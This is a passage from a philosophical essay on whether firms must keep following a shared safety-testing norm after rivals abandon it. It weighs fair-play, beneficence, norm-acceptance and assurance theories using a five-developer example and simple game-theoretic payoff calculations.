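Tosi compares the rules of a scheme to the terms of a contract. Someone who accepts the scheme's benefits has to follow its rules and may not choose another way to reciprocate. If D offered its rivals $4 million a year instead of testing, it would be imposing its own terms on rivals who had offered different ones. So fair play can require something that the duty not to endanger users does not. A developer that finds serious dangers by its own equally good method wrongs no user, but it may wrong its rivals if it keeps the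 benefits of their scheme without following the rules.

The philosopher Michael Huemer objects that some rules do no good. In his example, passengers in a leaking lifeboat let Bob decide what to do. Bob tells them to bail out the water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts, and pay $50 each to Sally, who helped him get elected. Huemer thinks that fairness requires only the bailing. Tosi thinks it requires more than that if the rules as a whole are effective. People often disagree about which measures work, and if nobody could be bound by a rule they thought useless, they could not make the compromises that keep the boat afloat.

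That is a good argument for being able to bind oneself by agreement, but it is less convincing where nobody has agreed to anything and the duty comes only from accepting benefits. If D sincerely thought one of the customary tests was worthless, fairness might require it to raise this with the others before dropping the test. It is harder to believe that D would have to pay for the test indefinitely because it once profited from the trade's good name.

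### The pond with ten children

Fair play concerns people who have gained from one another's efforts. People can also have a duty to help strangers who have done nothing for them, and others may neglect that duty too. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case from the philosopher Peter Singer. Ten adults beside a pond see ten children in the water who will drown without help. Any one of the adults could save all ten children, but if everyone helps, each has to save only one. Nine of the adults walk away.

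On one view, the last adult must now do the others' share and save all ten children. It makes no difference whether the others chose to leave or a fallen tree blocked their way. Act consequentialists can say this because saving all ten is the best outcome still available, even after accounting for the extra effort. Deontologists can agree if the burden on the rescuer is reasonable.

The rival view is that people must do only their fair share. L. Jonathan Cohen defended a version in 1981, and Liam Murphy has developed it furthest. In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposes a compliance condition, under which a principle that tells people to do good should not require more of a person when they expect less compliance from others. Murphy's own principle, which he later called the collective principle of beneficence, satisfies this condition. It requires each person to do as much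 good as they can, but not to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone complied.

The principle treats beneficence as a shared project. The duty belongs to the group of people who are able to help, and each member is responsible for a fair share of it. Murphy also uses this idea to explain why many people find utilitarianism absurdly demanding. He thinks they object mainly to making up for what others fail to do, and less to the size of the sacrifice. If he is right, people should find a heavy burden much easier to accept when everyone carries one.

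Suppose that products from a long-bankrupt company injured people who now need $10 million a year in medical care. None of the five developers caused the injuries, but only they can pay, and equal shares would be fair. The table shows what each paying developer would owe, in millions of dollars a year.

| Developers that pay | Each owes under Murphy's cap | Total raised under the cap | Each owes if payers take up the slack |
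|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

When D and E refuse to pay, A still owes $2 million, but no more, even though some of the injured go without care. Murphy's condition limits how much other people's default can add to a person's burden, but it does not let anyone do less than their original share. It therefore does not support a developer that stops paying because its rivals have stopped.

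The cap applies to how much a person must sacrifice, not to how much good they must do. When others don't do their part, someone may have to act differently, as long as this takes no more than their share of sacrifice. If $2 million can now do the most good by paying for the most urgent operations, A should spend it on those. And if the last adult at the pond could fetch all ten children in one boat trip, saving ten would take no greater sacrifice than saving one.

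### Whether compliers should take up the slack

David Miller, a political philosopher, gives a different reason for limiting people's duty to their fair share. He argues that the adults who walk away from the pond, unlike a fallen tree, are moral agents responsible for their failure, so it would be wrong to make someone who has done nothing wrong do their share. Kugelberg and Stemplowska answer that we do not usually refuse to help victims of wrongdoing on the grounds that someone else is to blame. A passer-by who finds a stabbed man should call an ambulance, even though the attacker is the one who ought to deal with the consequences.

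Neither Murphy nor Miller thinks that the last adult may let nine children drown. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though he thinks it applies to recurring emergencies. Miller says that the adult has a humanitarian duty, but not a duty of justice, to save the other children. These concessions are sensible, but they weaken the pond example as support for a cap. Murphy also then has to explain why a drowning child nearby should count for more than someone who will die next month for lack of medical care.

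Philosophers disagree even about whether taking up the slack is unfair. Murphy says that a principle requiring it is not unfair in the standard sense, although one can defend calling it unfair. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, argues that such a principle is unfair in an ordinary sense, because it distributes responsibilities unfairly. Horton seems to be right about the word "unfair", but this does not show that the last adult may leave, because the unfairness gives that adult a complaint against the nine who left and none against the children. Kugelberg and Stemplowska suggest that meeting urgent needs may require accepting some unfairness when others do not comply.

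One could keep Murphy's idea of a shared duty but divide the duty again whenever somebody fails to do their part. If five of the ten adults leave, the remaining five must save two children each. Murphy has to reject this because it increases a person's burden when others fail, so he must fix everyone's share at a particular moment. Zofia Stemplowska objects that no moment is better than any other. If one adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another arrives twenty seconds later, it is unclear when to fix the shares. The developers would face the same problem if one of them closed and a new one opened during the year.

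Victor Tadros raises another objection. Suppose one adult saves all ten children with no noticeable sacrifice. If shares are fixed, the other nine adults still have a duty to save one child each, although no children are left in the water. Stemplowska argues that anyone who naturally responds that these duties have lapsed because there is nothing more to do already accepts that a person's duty depends on what remains to be done after others have acted.

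This second objection is stronger against a fixed quota than against a cap. Under the compliance condition, a person's burden may not rise when others do less, but it may fall when others do more. Murphy would still have to explain why other people's conduct may reduce someone's duty but never increase it. He could say that people have grounds to complain about doing someone else's share, but not about being spared effort. That seems a reasonable answer, but it does not solve the problem of choosing the moment.

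Tadros criticises one intermediate position, that compliers must do more than their fair share but less than they would have to if an accident had kept the others away. Finley reaches another by combining fairness with the duty to rescue, concluding that each person must do a fair share of the world's rescues but has some choice about which ones to join. *Moral Obligations in Conditions of Partial Compliance* (Igneski 2024) is a more recent contribution to the debate.

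In the medical fund example, taking up the slack seems right when the extra cost is moderate. A would pay $1.3 million more after D and E refused, and injured people would get care they badly need. If everyone else refused, A would have to pay $10 million, and a limit on how much people must sacrifice for strangers would probably excuse it from paying part of that. This limit does not depend on why the cost is high, so it would apply equally if the other four had gone bankrupt.

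### Why the cap does not cover harm

Murphy applies the compliance condition only to beneficence. Each person separately has a duty not to harm others, so one person's failure to comply leaves no part of that duty for others to take over. When D and E leave the laboratory and A's share of the cost rises from $3 million to $5 million, A can't use the condition to keep its bill at $3 million, because it is paying to make its own product safe.

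The condition does apply if someone asks A to make up for what D has failed to do. A could buy D's heater, test it and warn D's customers about any faults. This would help people whom A has not endangered, so Murphy's cap would limit how much A had to spend on it. If A already knew that the heater was about to catch fire, a warning would take almost no money or effort, so the cap would not excuse A's silence.

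Tests for misuse are harder to classify. A criminal who hurts someone with A's product uses something that A supplied, so the tests look like part of taking care not to harm. But they also help protect the public from somebody else's crime. Suppose they count as beneficence, and the $1 million A spends on them each year is part of its fair share. If D and E leave the gap open and the tests become useless, A may stop running them. But under Murphy's principle, A must still give up as much as it would have if everyone had complied, as long as it can do good with the money in some other way.

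## Whether a norm binds because people accept it

*Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (Nieswandt 2024) uses football's offside rule to separate the reason for having a rule from a player's reason to follow it. The rule exists because it makes matches livelier. But an offside goal is disallowed because the rules forbid it, even though the goal might well have livened up the match. A safety norm may work the same way. A's reasons to test have so far all been reasons for having the tests, such as protecting users or sharing a burden fairly. The existence of the norm might also give A a duty to test.

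One can test whether a norm binds because people accept it by removing the other reasons to follow it. Suppose A keeps paying its share of the laboratory but tests its product by its own method, which finds as many faults and takes as long as the customary tests. Its users are just as safe, and A saves nothing at its rivals' expense. If A still ought to run the customary tests, the norm itself must be part of the reason.

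### The deflationary view

On the deflationary view, norms never add duties of their own. A norm changes how people behave and what they expect, and ordinary moral principles then apply to the new facts, as with driving on the right. *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (Valentini 2024) rejects this view but lists three principles that can explain many of the duties norms seem to create, namely not exposing others to a risk of harm, honouring their legitimate expectations, and not free riding on their cooperation. A norm can even create a duty to work against it. *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?* (Monti 2023) gives an example in which people follow a norm of returning escaped slaves to their owners, so a man must not tell anyone where his friend is hiding.

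If this view is right, D and E's rejection of the norm matters only if it changes the danger, the burden of taking care, the good that A's tests do, or the benefits A gets from its rivals. A does nothing wrong by using its own method.

In *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, Lovett (2025) argues against the deflationary view by comparing two cities. Londoners queue for buses, and a Londoner who jumps the queue acts wrongly. Romans don't queue, and the quickest do nothing wrong by getting on first. Lovett asks why moral reasons that are independent of norms should differ between the two cities.

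A deflationist can answer that a queue-jumper takes somebody's place in London but not in Rome. Lovett's case of tipping is harder for them to explain. Diners in New York ought to tip 20 per cent even at restaurants where the waiters earn more than the diners, so the reason can't be to keep waiters out of poverty. The reason also can't always be that waiters expect a tip. As Valentini points out, a customer known never to tip disappoints nobody, yet the norm still requires a tip. Monti makes the same point about people who announce that they will ignore a norm. If D's duty to test came only from other people's expectations, D could cancel it by giving everyone enough notice.

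Other cases involve neither harm nor expectations. In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini describes her father-in-law stopping at a red light in a German village late at night, with no car, person or speed camera in sight. She admits most southern Italians would see nothing wrong with driving on. In a more persuasive case, a family at a campsite borrows an absent neighbour's grill, cleans it and puts it back before the neighbour returns. Nobody is worse off, but most people would say the family should have asked.

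Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, defends a modified deflationary view. Moral principles about property, for example, are too general to settle exactly what people may do with one another's things. Rules supply the details, but all their moral force comes from the underlying principles. People also have to set aside their own judgement about when a rule serves its purpose, which may explain why a driver stops at an empty crossroads.

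Klosko is writing about law, where a state can decide the details, ideally by democratic means. No authority does this for the five developers. Still, a custom can settle which faults count as serious, and an engineer in a hurry to release a product is a poor judge of whether a test is necessary. This gives A a reason to be cautious about replacing the customary tests, unless it can show that its own method works.

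### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini thinks that norms can bind people because of who supports them. The argument has four steps:

1. A norm exists in a group when enough people publicly accept it. To accept it, a person must believe that people ought to follow it and have a robust intention that it serve as a general standard. Valentini calls such an intention a commitment.
2. People have a pro tanto duty to respect one another's commitments, if these are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them is not too costly.
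3. Someone who ignores a norm fails to respect the commitments of the people who support it.
4. So people have a pro tanto duty to follow norms whose supporters' commitments meet these conditions.

The second step excludes commitments that result from coercion or brainwashing, and commitments to treat some people as inferior. It does not require the person with the duty to agree with the norm. A visitor should take off their shoes in a Hindu temple out of respect for the worshippers, even if the visitor finds their reasons unconvincing.

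Like Southwood and Eriksson, Valentini thinks a norm can survive a lapse in compliance, such as when villagers are too distressed by news of a violent attack to queue properly for the bus one morning.

If D and E reject the norm, A, B and C still support it. Valentini does not say how many supporters are enough, but if three are, D and E still have a pro tanto duty to test, out of respect for those three, unless testing is too burdensome. A's duty is presumably weaker, because it now has two other supporters to respect instead of four. A's equally good method does not release it from that duty if B and C are committed to everyone's running the customary tests.

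Lovett denies that other people's commitments generally bind us. Suppose a Parisian is committed to Londoners playing rock-paper-scissors for places on the bus instead of queuing. The commitment isn't immoral, and following it would be little trouble for Londoners who don't care how they board. They still have no duty to play, and they would have none even if all of France shared the commitment. One could reply that they do have a duty, but a very light one. Lovett answers that duties to follow norms would then be equally light, and some are weightier than that. In England, for example, an aunt who constantly comments on her nephew's love life owes him a heartfelt apology.

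The example shows that a commitment cannot bind anybody without some further standing. Lovett thinks whose commitments count depends on the norms themselves. B and C may have a say in how D tests because they belong to the same trade, while an equally committed company in another trade has no say.

Nieswandt doubts that even a neighbour's commitment is enough. She imagines a man who parades down the street every morning dressed only in the national flag and would like passers-by to stand to attention. She thinks they have no duty to do so, and that if they had any reason, it would be his happiness. In her words, "reasons for duties just ain't in the head". She also asks why it should matter that a commitment is part of a social practice, if the duty is simply to respect commitments. This question becomes more pressing as support for a norm dwindles. If B is the last developer that cares about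 the customary tests, the norm no longer exists, but B's commitment is just as sincere, and Valentini's principle seems to give A a duty to respect it anyway.

The condition about cost is also hard to apply. Nieswandt imagines an apprentice baker who refuses to serve customers with plastic bags because she is committed to sustainability. The master baker might have to accommodate her, or might say that the lost sales cost too much, and the theory supports either answer. It is equally unclear whether $5 million a year is too much for A to spend out of respect for B and C.

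Klosko makes a related objection, that respect for commitments is too weak to support demanding duties, such as paying a large part of one's income in tax or risking one's life in the army. Valentini accepts that the duty to obey the law may be rather weak in itself, and says that other moral reasons often supply most of its force. This seems sensible for the testing norm too. Respect for B and C might explain why A should consult them before changing its methods, but it hardly explains why A should spend millions of dollars. The danger to users is a much better reason for the spending.

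Two further objections concern the commitments themselves. Lovett argues that people absorb most norms without thinking about them, so following a norm shows little respect for anyone's rational choices. In an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, three-year-olds watched an adult use a bat to push a block across a table into a gutter. When a puppet called Max tipped the table instead, the children told him off, although nobody had told them there was a right way to do it. This is good evidence about how children pick up norms, but weaker evidence about companies, which may have debated at length whether to test.

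Testini objects that a person normally intends only their own actions, so they cannot simply intend that everybody follow a rule. He proposes requiring that a norm's supporters also want it to be a general standard. Valentini's counterexample is Luigi, a devout Catholic committed to going to church on Sundays even though he finds it boring. Testini answers that Luigi must at least want a world in which people go. Under this requirement, C would not count as a supporter if it tested its own products but hoped that D would skip the tests and ruin itself. Testini admits that the change makes little difference to the rest of the theory.

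### Being bound as a good in itself

The philosopher David Owens holds that some norms bind people because it is good for them to be bound. As Testini explains it, a father may help his daughter out of love, but she also needs him to be obliged to help her, as a point of loyalty between them. The value of this obligation depends on other people recognising it. Rules that a family made up for itself would lack the richness and stability of the rules its society shares. Similarly, Owens says that in sport it is valuable to face a rival under rules that bind both sides.

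Climbing partners who check each other's knots could have such an interest in being bound to each other. It is much less plausible that companies do. If the testing norm matters only because it keeps products safe, Owens's theory gives the developers no further duty. If the bond between members of the trade also has some value, A, B and C can keep that bond among themselves, but it is hard to see how they could share it with D and E, who no longer recognise it.

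The main difficulty is moving from the claim that a practice would be good to the claim that people have a duty. Monti argues that the value of being answerable for something is the wrong kind of reason to conclude that one is answerable for it. Suppose Monti's neighbour Ann demands that he keep flowers on his balcony, and it would be good if all the residents were answerable to one another for their flowers. This gives the residents a reason to start such a practice, but it doesn't show that Monti already owes it to Ann to keep flowers.

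Testini frames the problem using two kinds of weight that reasons can have. Some reasons make an act obligatory, while others only make it permissible. Altruistic reasons can justify a generous act without requiring it, and the good of being bound by a norm seems to work the same way. It makes it reasonable for people to submit to the norm but doesn't require them to.

If a norm binds only people who have accepted it, those who reject it may escape blame they deserve. Testini compares two tourists who walk into a Hindu temple with their shoes on. One has no intention of respecting local customs, and the other means to respect them but is distracted. On this view, the distracted tourist is more to blame, which is the wrong way round. Similarly, B would be more to blame for bungling a test it meant to run than D would be for refusing to test at all. Owens wants to avoid this result, since he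 says people can be subject to norms they never chose, but Testini doubts that Owens's theory allows him to say so.

### Commitments that people make together

D and E would find it hardest to leave if the five developers had committed themselves together. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people form a joint commitment when each openly shows that they are ready to be committed with the others, and all of them know this. In a large group, this can happen gradually. They are then committed as a body to upholding the rule, and because the commitment belongs to all of them, no member can cancel it alone. Each also has the standing to rebuke the others for breaking the rule. Gilbert does not think the resulting obligation is specifically moral.

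On this view, D and E remain bound after announcing that they reject the norm, and A, B and C can hold them to it. A also needs the others' agreement to leave, even for a better method. But the view needs evidence that the five committed themselves together. Strangers at a bus stop don't seem to have done so, and a tourist who has joined in nothing should still queue. A small trade that set up a shared laboratory is more likely to have made a joint commitment. If each developer had simply noticed that the others tested and decided to do the same, they would have made five separate commitments, and D and E would not be breaking a joint one.

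### Choosing between several good rules

T.M. Scanlon's principle of established practices gives general acceptance a more limited role, that of choosing between rules that are equally good. As Monti sets it out, it is wrong to violate a principle if:

1. people need some principle to govern an activity,
2. several different principles would do this in a way that nobody could reasonably reject, and
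3. people in the community generally accept this one.

For example, the trade might need a rule about how long to test, and three or four months might be equally defensible. If developers generally accept four months, it is wrong to stop after three. Scanlon wants to explain how such a principle can bind people who do not accept it, so D and E's disagreement does not excuse them. But acceptance must be general, and three developers out of five is a borderline case. If three is too few, the principle no longer requires four months, but each developer must still test in some way that nobody could reasonably reject.

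Monti objects that the principle fails on two readings. It may mean that people need an established practice. That gives them a reason to support the practice and not destroy it, but most single violations would not destroy it. Or it may mean that it would be valuable for people to be answerable under some principle, which is again the wrong kind of reason. In Monti's example, a building's residents may not hold parties after 8 p.m., though a limit of 10 p.m. would have been just as good. Their acceptance of 8 p.m. breaks the tie between the two rules, but something else must explain why either is binding.

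The objection to the first reading is weaker in a very small group. One Londoner who jumps a queue does not endanger queuing, but if A abandons the customary tests after D and E have left, the practice may well collapse. A's reason to support the practice is therefore also a reason to comply with it.

### Holding one another accountable

Monti's own explanation starts from what people demand of one another. For Monti, having an obligation means that somebody can appropriately demand that you act in a certain way. The argument runs:

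1. Ann demands that Monti end his party by 8 p.m., on the ground that residents hold one another to this rule.
2. People have equal standing, so it can't be appropriate for Ann to demand this of Monti but inappropriate for him to demand it of her in similar circumstances.
3. Ann therefore cannot object when Monti makes the same demand, without undermining her own right to make it.
4. If it is also valuable for them to be answerable to each other in this way, Ann has an obligation to keep to the rule.

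The value condition prevents people from binding themselves to a vicious rule, such as torturing young people for minor sins. Monti thinks this argument avoids the objection to Owens and Scanlon because the duty comes from the demands and the value together.

Whether a demand creates a new duty for whoever makes it also depends on the reason behind it. When Monti stopped Ann from beating her dog, he was appealing to the dog's suffering, so he did not create a new duty for himself. If Ann had a duty not to be cruel to animals, he already had it too. Likewise, if A tells D, "You are endangering your customers," it appeals to a duty that does not come from the norm. But if A says, "In this trade we run these tests," it binds itself to run them too, and can't excuse itself by pointing to its own method.

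If D and E made such demands for years, they can't now object that nothing justifies making the same demand of them. They would have to argue that the practice has no value. Monti does not say how long a past demand keeps binding someone who has renounced the rule. A new developer that has never demanded anything of its rivals would not be bound unless it engaged with them in some similar way, such as by publicly showing that it was ready to hold them to the rule. Lovett sees this as a weakness in any explanation that relies on equal standing. People who break norms are usually dissenters rather than hypocrites. Someone who opposes tipping, for example, may leave no tip and not want anyone else to leave one either. The objection is serious for a safety norm because a developer could escape the duty by never criticising anybody.

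When people first demand that others follow a new norm, the demand is not yet appropriate, because nobody is answerable for following the norm. Monti regards these first demands as invitations to build a valuable practice. In a trade where nobody has ever run tests, A could reasonably start asking its rivals to run them, although they would not yet owe this to A.

### Doing one's share of a common task

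Lovett bases the duty on a task that people have to carry out together, whatever they think of it:

1. People have collective obligations to achieve morally serious goals that require coordination, such as freeing a stranger from under a log that takes five people to lift.
2. These obligations are hard to fulfil, because people are selfish and do not know what others will do. Human beings readily follow norms, so a norm is often the most reliable means.
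3. People who are collectively obliged to achieve a goal are also collectively obliged to take the most reliable means to it. They must therefore maintain a norm that serves the goal.
4. Each person must do a fair share, which means making the kind of sacrifice that would be sufficient if everyone made it.
5. A fair share of maintaining a norm is normally to internalise it, which involves both complying with it and holding others to it.

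Londoners have a duty to queue because queuing helps them share places on buses fairly. Romans have the same goal but no queuing norm, so they have no duty to queue, though perhaps they should introduce the norm. Lovett counts a norm as good enough to bind people if it serves their goal better than whatever would most likely replace it, whether another norm or none.

This theory applies to some of the developers' tasks more than others. Lovett says that if each of the five people could easily lift the log alone, each would have an individual duty to lift it rather than a collective one. Similarly, a developer can look for ordinary faults in its own product without help, so its duty to do so is mainly individual. But developers do need to coordinate to share lists of dangers and close the gaps that a criminal could exploit. Even though D and E reject the norm, they still have to do their share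 of these tasks if it still helps.

If their departure makes the misuse tests useless, A may stop running them, as Björnsson's view also allows, but it must still do its fair share to set up a norm that would work. Lovett says that this may involve campaigning, following the norm before it is common, or both. This duty is much less definite than the duty to follow an existing norm. A might, for example, fulfil it by circulating a draft rule.

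Lovett answers four challenges to the theory. The first is that a queue-jumper wrongs the people in the queue in particular, even though everybody shares the collective obligation. Lovett replies that we owe it to people not to harm them foreseeably through our wrongdoing. A drunk driver wrongs everyone on the road by endangering them, but wrongs the person he hits more seriously. So if D breaks a binding norm, it especially wrongs the users this injures.

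Another challenge concerns norms that seem pointless, such as standing for grace at dinner in an Oxford or Cambridge college. Lovett thinks such rituals often serve a serious purpose by bringing a group together, but accepts that a norm with no point at all does not bind. Here the theory differs sharply from Valentini's. If one of the customary tests never finds anything and does no other good, D has no duty to run it under Lovett's theory, however strongly A, B and C believe in it.

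People can also break norms in secret. Evading tax on a cash payment that nobody will ever discover seems to make no difference to the norm of paying taxes. Lovett replies that people must internalise the norm, and that someone who has would not cheat even in secret. Lovett is right about what internalising a norm means, but it is less clear why someone who does everything else to support a norm must also internalise it.

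The hardest challenge is similar. Suppose somebody spends all their money on advertisements that remind people to tip, but never tips. They may do more for the norm than anyone who only complies with it. Lovett thinks they still act wrongly, because they hold others to a rule they ignore and so treat themselves as superior. D would do the same if it funded a campaign for safety tests but released its own products untested. Lovett admits that this explanation comes from a different idea, about equality between people, and that the fair share theory does not cover such cases by itself.

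### Acceptance, compliance and the underlying task

Two hypothetical trades show how far these theories disagree. In the first, all five developers sincerely believe they ought to test, but none has done so for years because it would cost them sales. In the second, all five test out of habit, and none thinks anybody has to.

Monti's definition of a convention requires most members both to comply and to hold one another accountable, so neither trade has one. Scanlon's principle could apply to the first trade, because it depends only on what people accept. Valentini's theory appears to give the same result, but this is doubtful because she requires a robust intention. A villager who stops believing in the queue whenever he arrives last does not really accept it, and nor, perhaps, does a developer that abandons the tests whenever they cost it sales. Acceptance in Valentini's sense can survive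 an occasional lapse more easily than years of convenient ones. The second trade has a habit but no norm for people to respect. For a deflationist, that habit can still matter, because customers may have come to rely on it.

Lovett's theory also requires people to accept a norm before they have a duty to follow it. But the collective obligation behind the norm does not depend on acceptance or compliance, so the developers in both trades would have to act on any serious danger that they could prevent only together.

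The table compares the theories in the original case, leaving aside each developer's individual duty to protect its own users.

| Theory | Why the norm binds | If D and E reject it but A, B and C keep it | If all five drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary view | It does not bind by itself | The norm adds no duty | The norm adds no duty |
| Valentini | Its supporters are committed to it | All five are bound, if three supporters are enough and the cost is not too high | No duty |
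| Owens | Being bound is good in itself | A, B and C may still be bound to one another | No duty |
| Gilbert | The members committed themselves together | All five are bound | No duty, if they agreed to end it |
| Scanlon | People generally accept this rule out of several good ones | All five are bound, if three out of five is general acceptance | No duty to follow this rule |
| Monti | Members hold one another to it, and this is valuable | A, B and C are bound; D and E may be, through their past demands | No duty until a new practice develops |
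| Lovett | It helps with a collective obligation | All five are bound, if the norm still helps | A duty to help set up a useful norm |

More than one of these theories could be partly right. Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, questions whether it is worth looking for a single principle behind every binding norm, from queuing to the offside rule. The developers may have a common task, as Lovett says, and A may also have bound itself by years of criticising its rivals. D could then refute one of these claims and still face the other. To answer both, it would have to show that the norm no longer does any good, which is much easier to argue about the misuse tests than about the shared lists of known dangers.

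## Assurance, exploitation and the collapse of norms

A may accept that it owes something to its users and rivals, but still object to being the only developer that acts on that obligation. It may argue that when it holds back and its rivals don't, they exploit it, and that nobody has to accept exploitation. On this view, A has to test only if it has assurance, meaning good reason to believe that enough others will test too.

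### Hobbes on when it is safe to comply

The argument goes back to *Leviathan* (1651), in which Hobbes describes "laws of nature" that people can work out by reasoning about how to stay alive. For example, they should keep their agreements and treat one another as equals. These laws always bind a person "to a desire they should take place", but their purpose is self-preservation, so nobody has to follow them alone and become prey to the rest.

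Hobbes limits this permission in two ways. Anyone who breaks the rules despite having enough security that others will keep them is seeking war. Even a person without that security owes "an unfeigned and constant endeavour" to follow them. So on his view A could not just wait for its trade to improve. It would have to look for ways to make testing safe for itself, perhaps by proposing that all five developers publish their results.

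Hobbes also limits the fears that can release someone from an agreement. If one party has to act first, fear that the other won't follow can cancel the agreement, but only if it comes from something that wasn't already known when the agreement was made. The testing norm isn't an agreement, but the same limit seems reasonable. All five developers have always known that testing reduces sales, so the open departure of D and E counts as something new, but the mere temptation to skip testing does not.

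The order in which people act matters too. Hobbes imagines a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever it pays. Hobbes replies that once one party has performed, the other can't use fear of default as an excuse, and that people who break agreements can stay in a group only if the other members mistakenly let them. If B and C have finished this year's tests, A can't claim to fear that they will skip them.

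### Hume's rowers

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume describes two men rowing a boat. They have promised each other nothing, but each pulls his oar because he supposes that the other will too. Hume thinks that rules about property developed slowly in the same way, as people learned from experience that others would leave their goods alone if they did the same.

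Hume points out that a single just act may do no good. If an honest man returns a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", the public is worse off, and the act makes sense only as part of a system that people generally follow. Hume writes that "my justice may be pernicious in every respect" if he cannot expect others to imitate his example.

A's tests against misuse achieve little if a criminal can simply use D's product instead, just as a lone rower only turns the boat in circles. But A's tests for ordinary faults protect its own users whatever the other developers do. Hume's argument therefore applies to only part of what the norm requires.

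Hume, too, thinks people can act without first having proof that others will. If each rower in a boat waited to see the other pull, the boat would never leave the shore. Once people have told each other that they will behave justly if others do, he thinks whoever has the first opportunity needs no further inducement, and this first act becomes an example to the rest.

He is mainly explaining people's motives here. He calls self-interest the "natural obligation" to justice and traces the moral obligation separately to sympathy with the public interest. One can agree that nobody would have invented rules of property without expecting others to keep them, and still think that a person ought to follow such a rule when others don't.

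### Isolation and assurance

Two different problems can leave everybody in a trade skipping the tests. Sen (1967) named them the isolation paradox and the assurance problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, and Hammond (2008) explains the difference in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would prefer everyone complying to everyone defecting. In the assurance problem, a player does best by complying if all the others comply, and by defecting otherwise.

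Rawls used the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that even citizens who were willing to pay their share of taxes would do so only if they were confident that others were paying too. A government therefore needs penalties even among people of good will, mainly to remove the suspicion that others are cheating, though it may rarely have to use them. An informal norm has no such penalties, but developers can still give each other some of the same reassurance by opening their laboratories to one another, or by each publicly pledging to test if the others do.

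In Rawls's view, people who lack assurance can still have duties. He held that everyone has a natural duty to comply with existing just institutions that apply to them, and to help create ones that don't exist yet, at least when this requires little sacrifice. In a trade where nobody had ever tested, the duty to help create institutions would require A to do something, such as draft a rule and find out who would join.

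In *Justice and Reciprocity* (2024), the political theorist Andrew Lister treats reciprocity as a possible limit on duties that have another basis. For example, people might owe one another fair terms because they are equals, but owe them only to those willing to offer the same. Someone who is willing but too ill to contribute would keep a full claim. On this view, A would still owe E its cooperation if E stopped testing because its laboratory had burned down, but not if E stopped to save money. For Hobbes, E's reason would make no difference, because A is equally exposed in both cases.

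Lister's condition is attractive when applied to what developers owe each other, but it doesn't obviously apply to what they owe their users, who have not refused to cooperate.

### How much assurance is enough

Suppose that A faces one other developer, which will comply with probability p. Complying earns A an amount a if the other complies and b if it doesn't. Defecting earns A c if the other complies and d if it doesn't. On average A can expect

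- pa + (1 − p)b from complying, and
- pc + (1 − p)d from defecting.

If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, complying is at least as good when

p ≥ (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Here d − b is what A loses by complying alone, and a − c is what it gains by complying when the other does. With a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, the probability that the other developer tests must be at least two thirds for testing to be at least as good for A as skipping. If A thinks that probability is one half, its expected payoff is 2 from testing and 2.5 from skipping. If both developers reason this way, they both skip testing and get 2 each. As in Regan's puzzle, both would have preferred the outcome in which they both test and get 4 each.

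More developers can make assurance harder to get. Suppose that A's tests bring a benefit only if all four other developers also test, and that each is equally likely to do so, independently of the rest. To be two thirds sure that all four will test, A has to be about 90% sure of each. If A needs only two of the four, just under 50% is enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Bicchieri uses in *The Rules We Live By*, a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. The formula doesn't apply because a is less than c, and A gains 1 by skipping, whatever the probability. A developer that says it would test if it could trust its rivals is describing the assurance problem. If its real payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, it would skip the tests even if it trusted its rivals completely.

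A penalty for skipping tests can help in both cases. A fine of 1 lowers the required probability in the assurance problem from two thirds to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, any fine above 1 makes testing the better choice whatever the other developer does.

Caring about the norm can have a similar effect. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, review a formula in which a player's utility is their earnings minus k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to another player. The number k measures how sensitive the player is to the norm. In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, a developer that tests alone gets 0 when it could have had 3, so the breach costs it 3. Both players' utilities then fall by 3k, because the formula counts a breach whoever commits it. Complying is now best if

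p ≥ (1 + 3k) / 6k

If k is below a third, no probability is high enough. If k is 1, A needs the same two thirds as before. The required probability stays above one half however large k is, because a player who cares more about the norm also minds being cheated more. So in this model, greater attachment to a norm reduces the need for assurance but never removes it.

All these payoffs leave out the public. Suppose A counts injuries to its users as seriously as its own earnings, and that its tests prevent harm worth h. If they do this whatever the other developer does, both a and b rise by h, and the required probability in the general formula becomes

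(d − b − h) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

This falls to zero when h equals d − b, the amount A loses by testing alone. If the tests prevent harm only when both developers run them, only a rises by h, which increases the denominator of the original fraction but leaves the numerator unchanged. The table gives the lowest probability at which testing is at least as good as skipping.

| What A's tests do for the public | Assurance problem (4, 0, 3, 2) | Prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 4, 1) |
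|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | Never |
| Prevent harm worth 2 if both test | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Prevent harm worth 2 whatever the other does | 0 | 0 |

The middle row describes the tests against misuse, and the bottom row those for ordinary accidents. If A gives its users' injuries their full weight, it may still need assurance before it runs the misuse tests. It needs none for the accident tests if the harm they prevent is at least as great as A's loss from running them alone. Even this condition favours A if most of that loss is profit that moves to its rivals.

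### Who is exploiting whom

A might reply that it objects to D's profiting from A's restraint, however large or small the amounts are, so the calculation does not address its objection.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in his 1996 book on exploitation, understood it roughly as taking unfair advantage of someone. D gains an advantage when it sells to A's customers while A is still testing. That isn't always unfair, since D would gain the same advantage if A were slow because its engineers were unskilled. The advantage looks unfair if the same norm binds D, or if customers trust D's product only because A, B and C have been careful. A may well then have a fair complaint.

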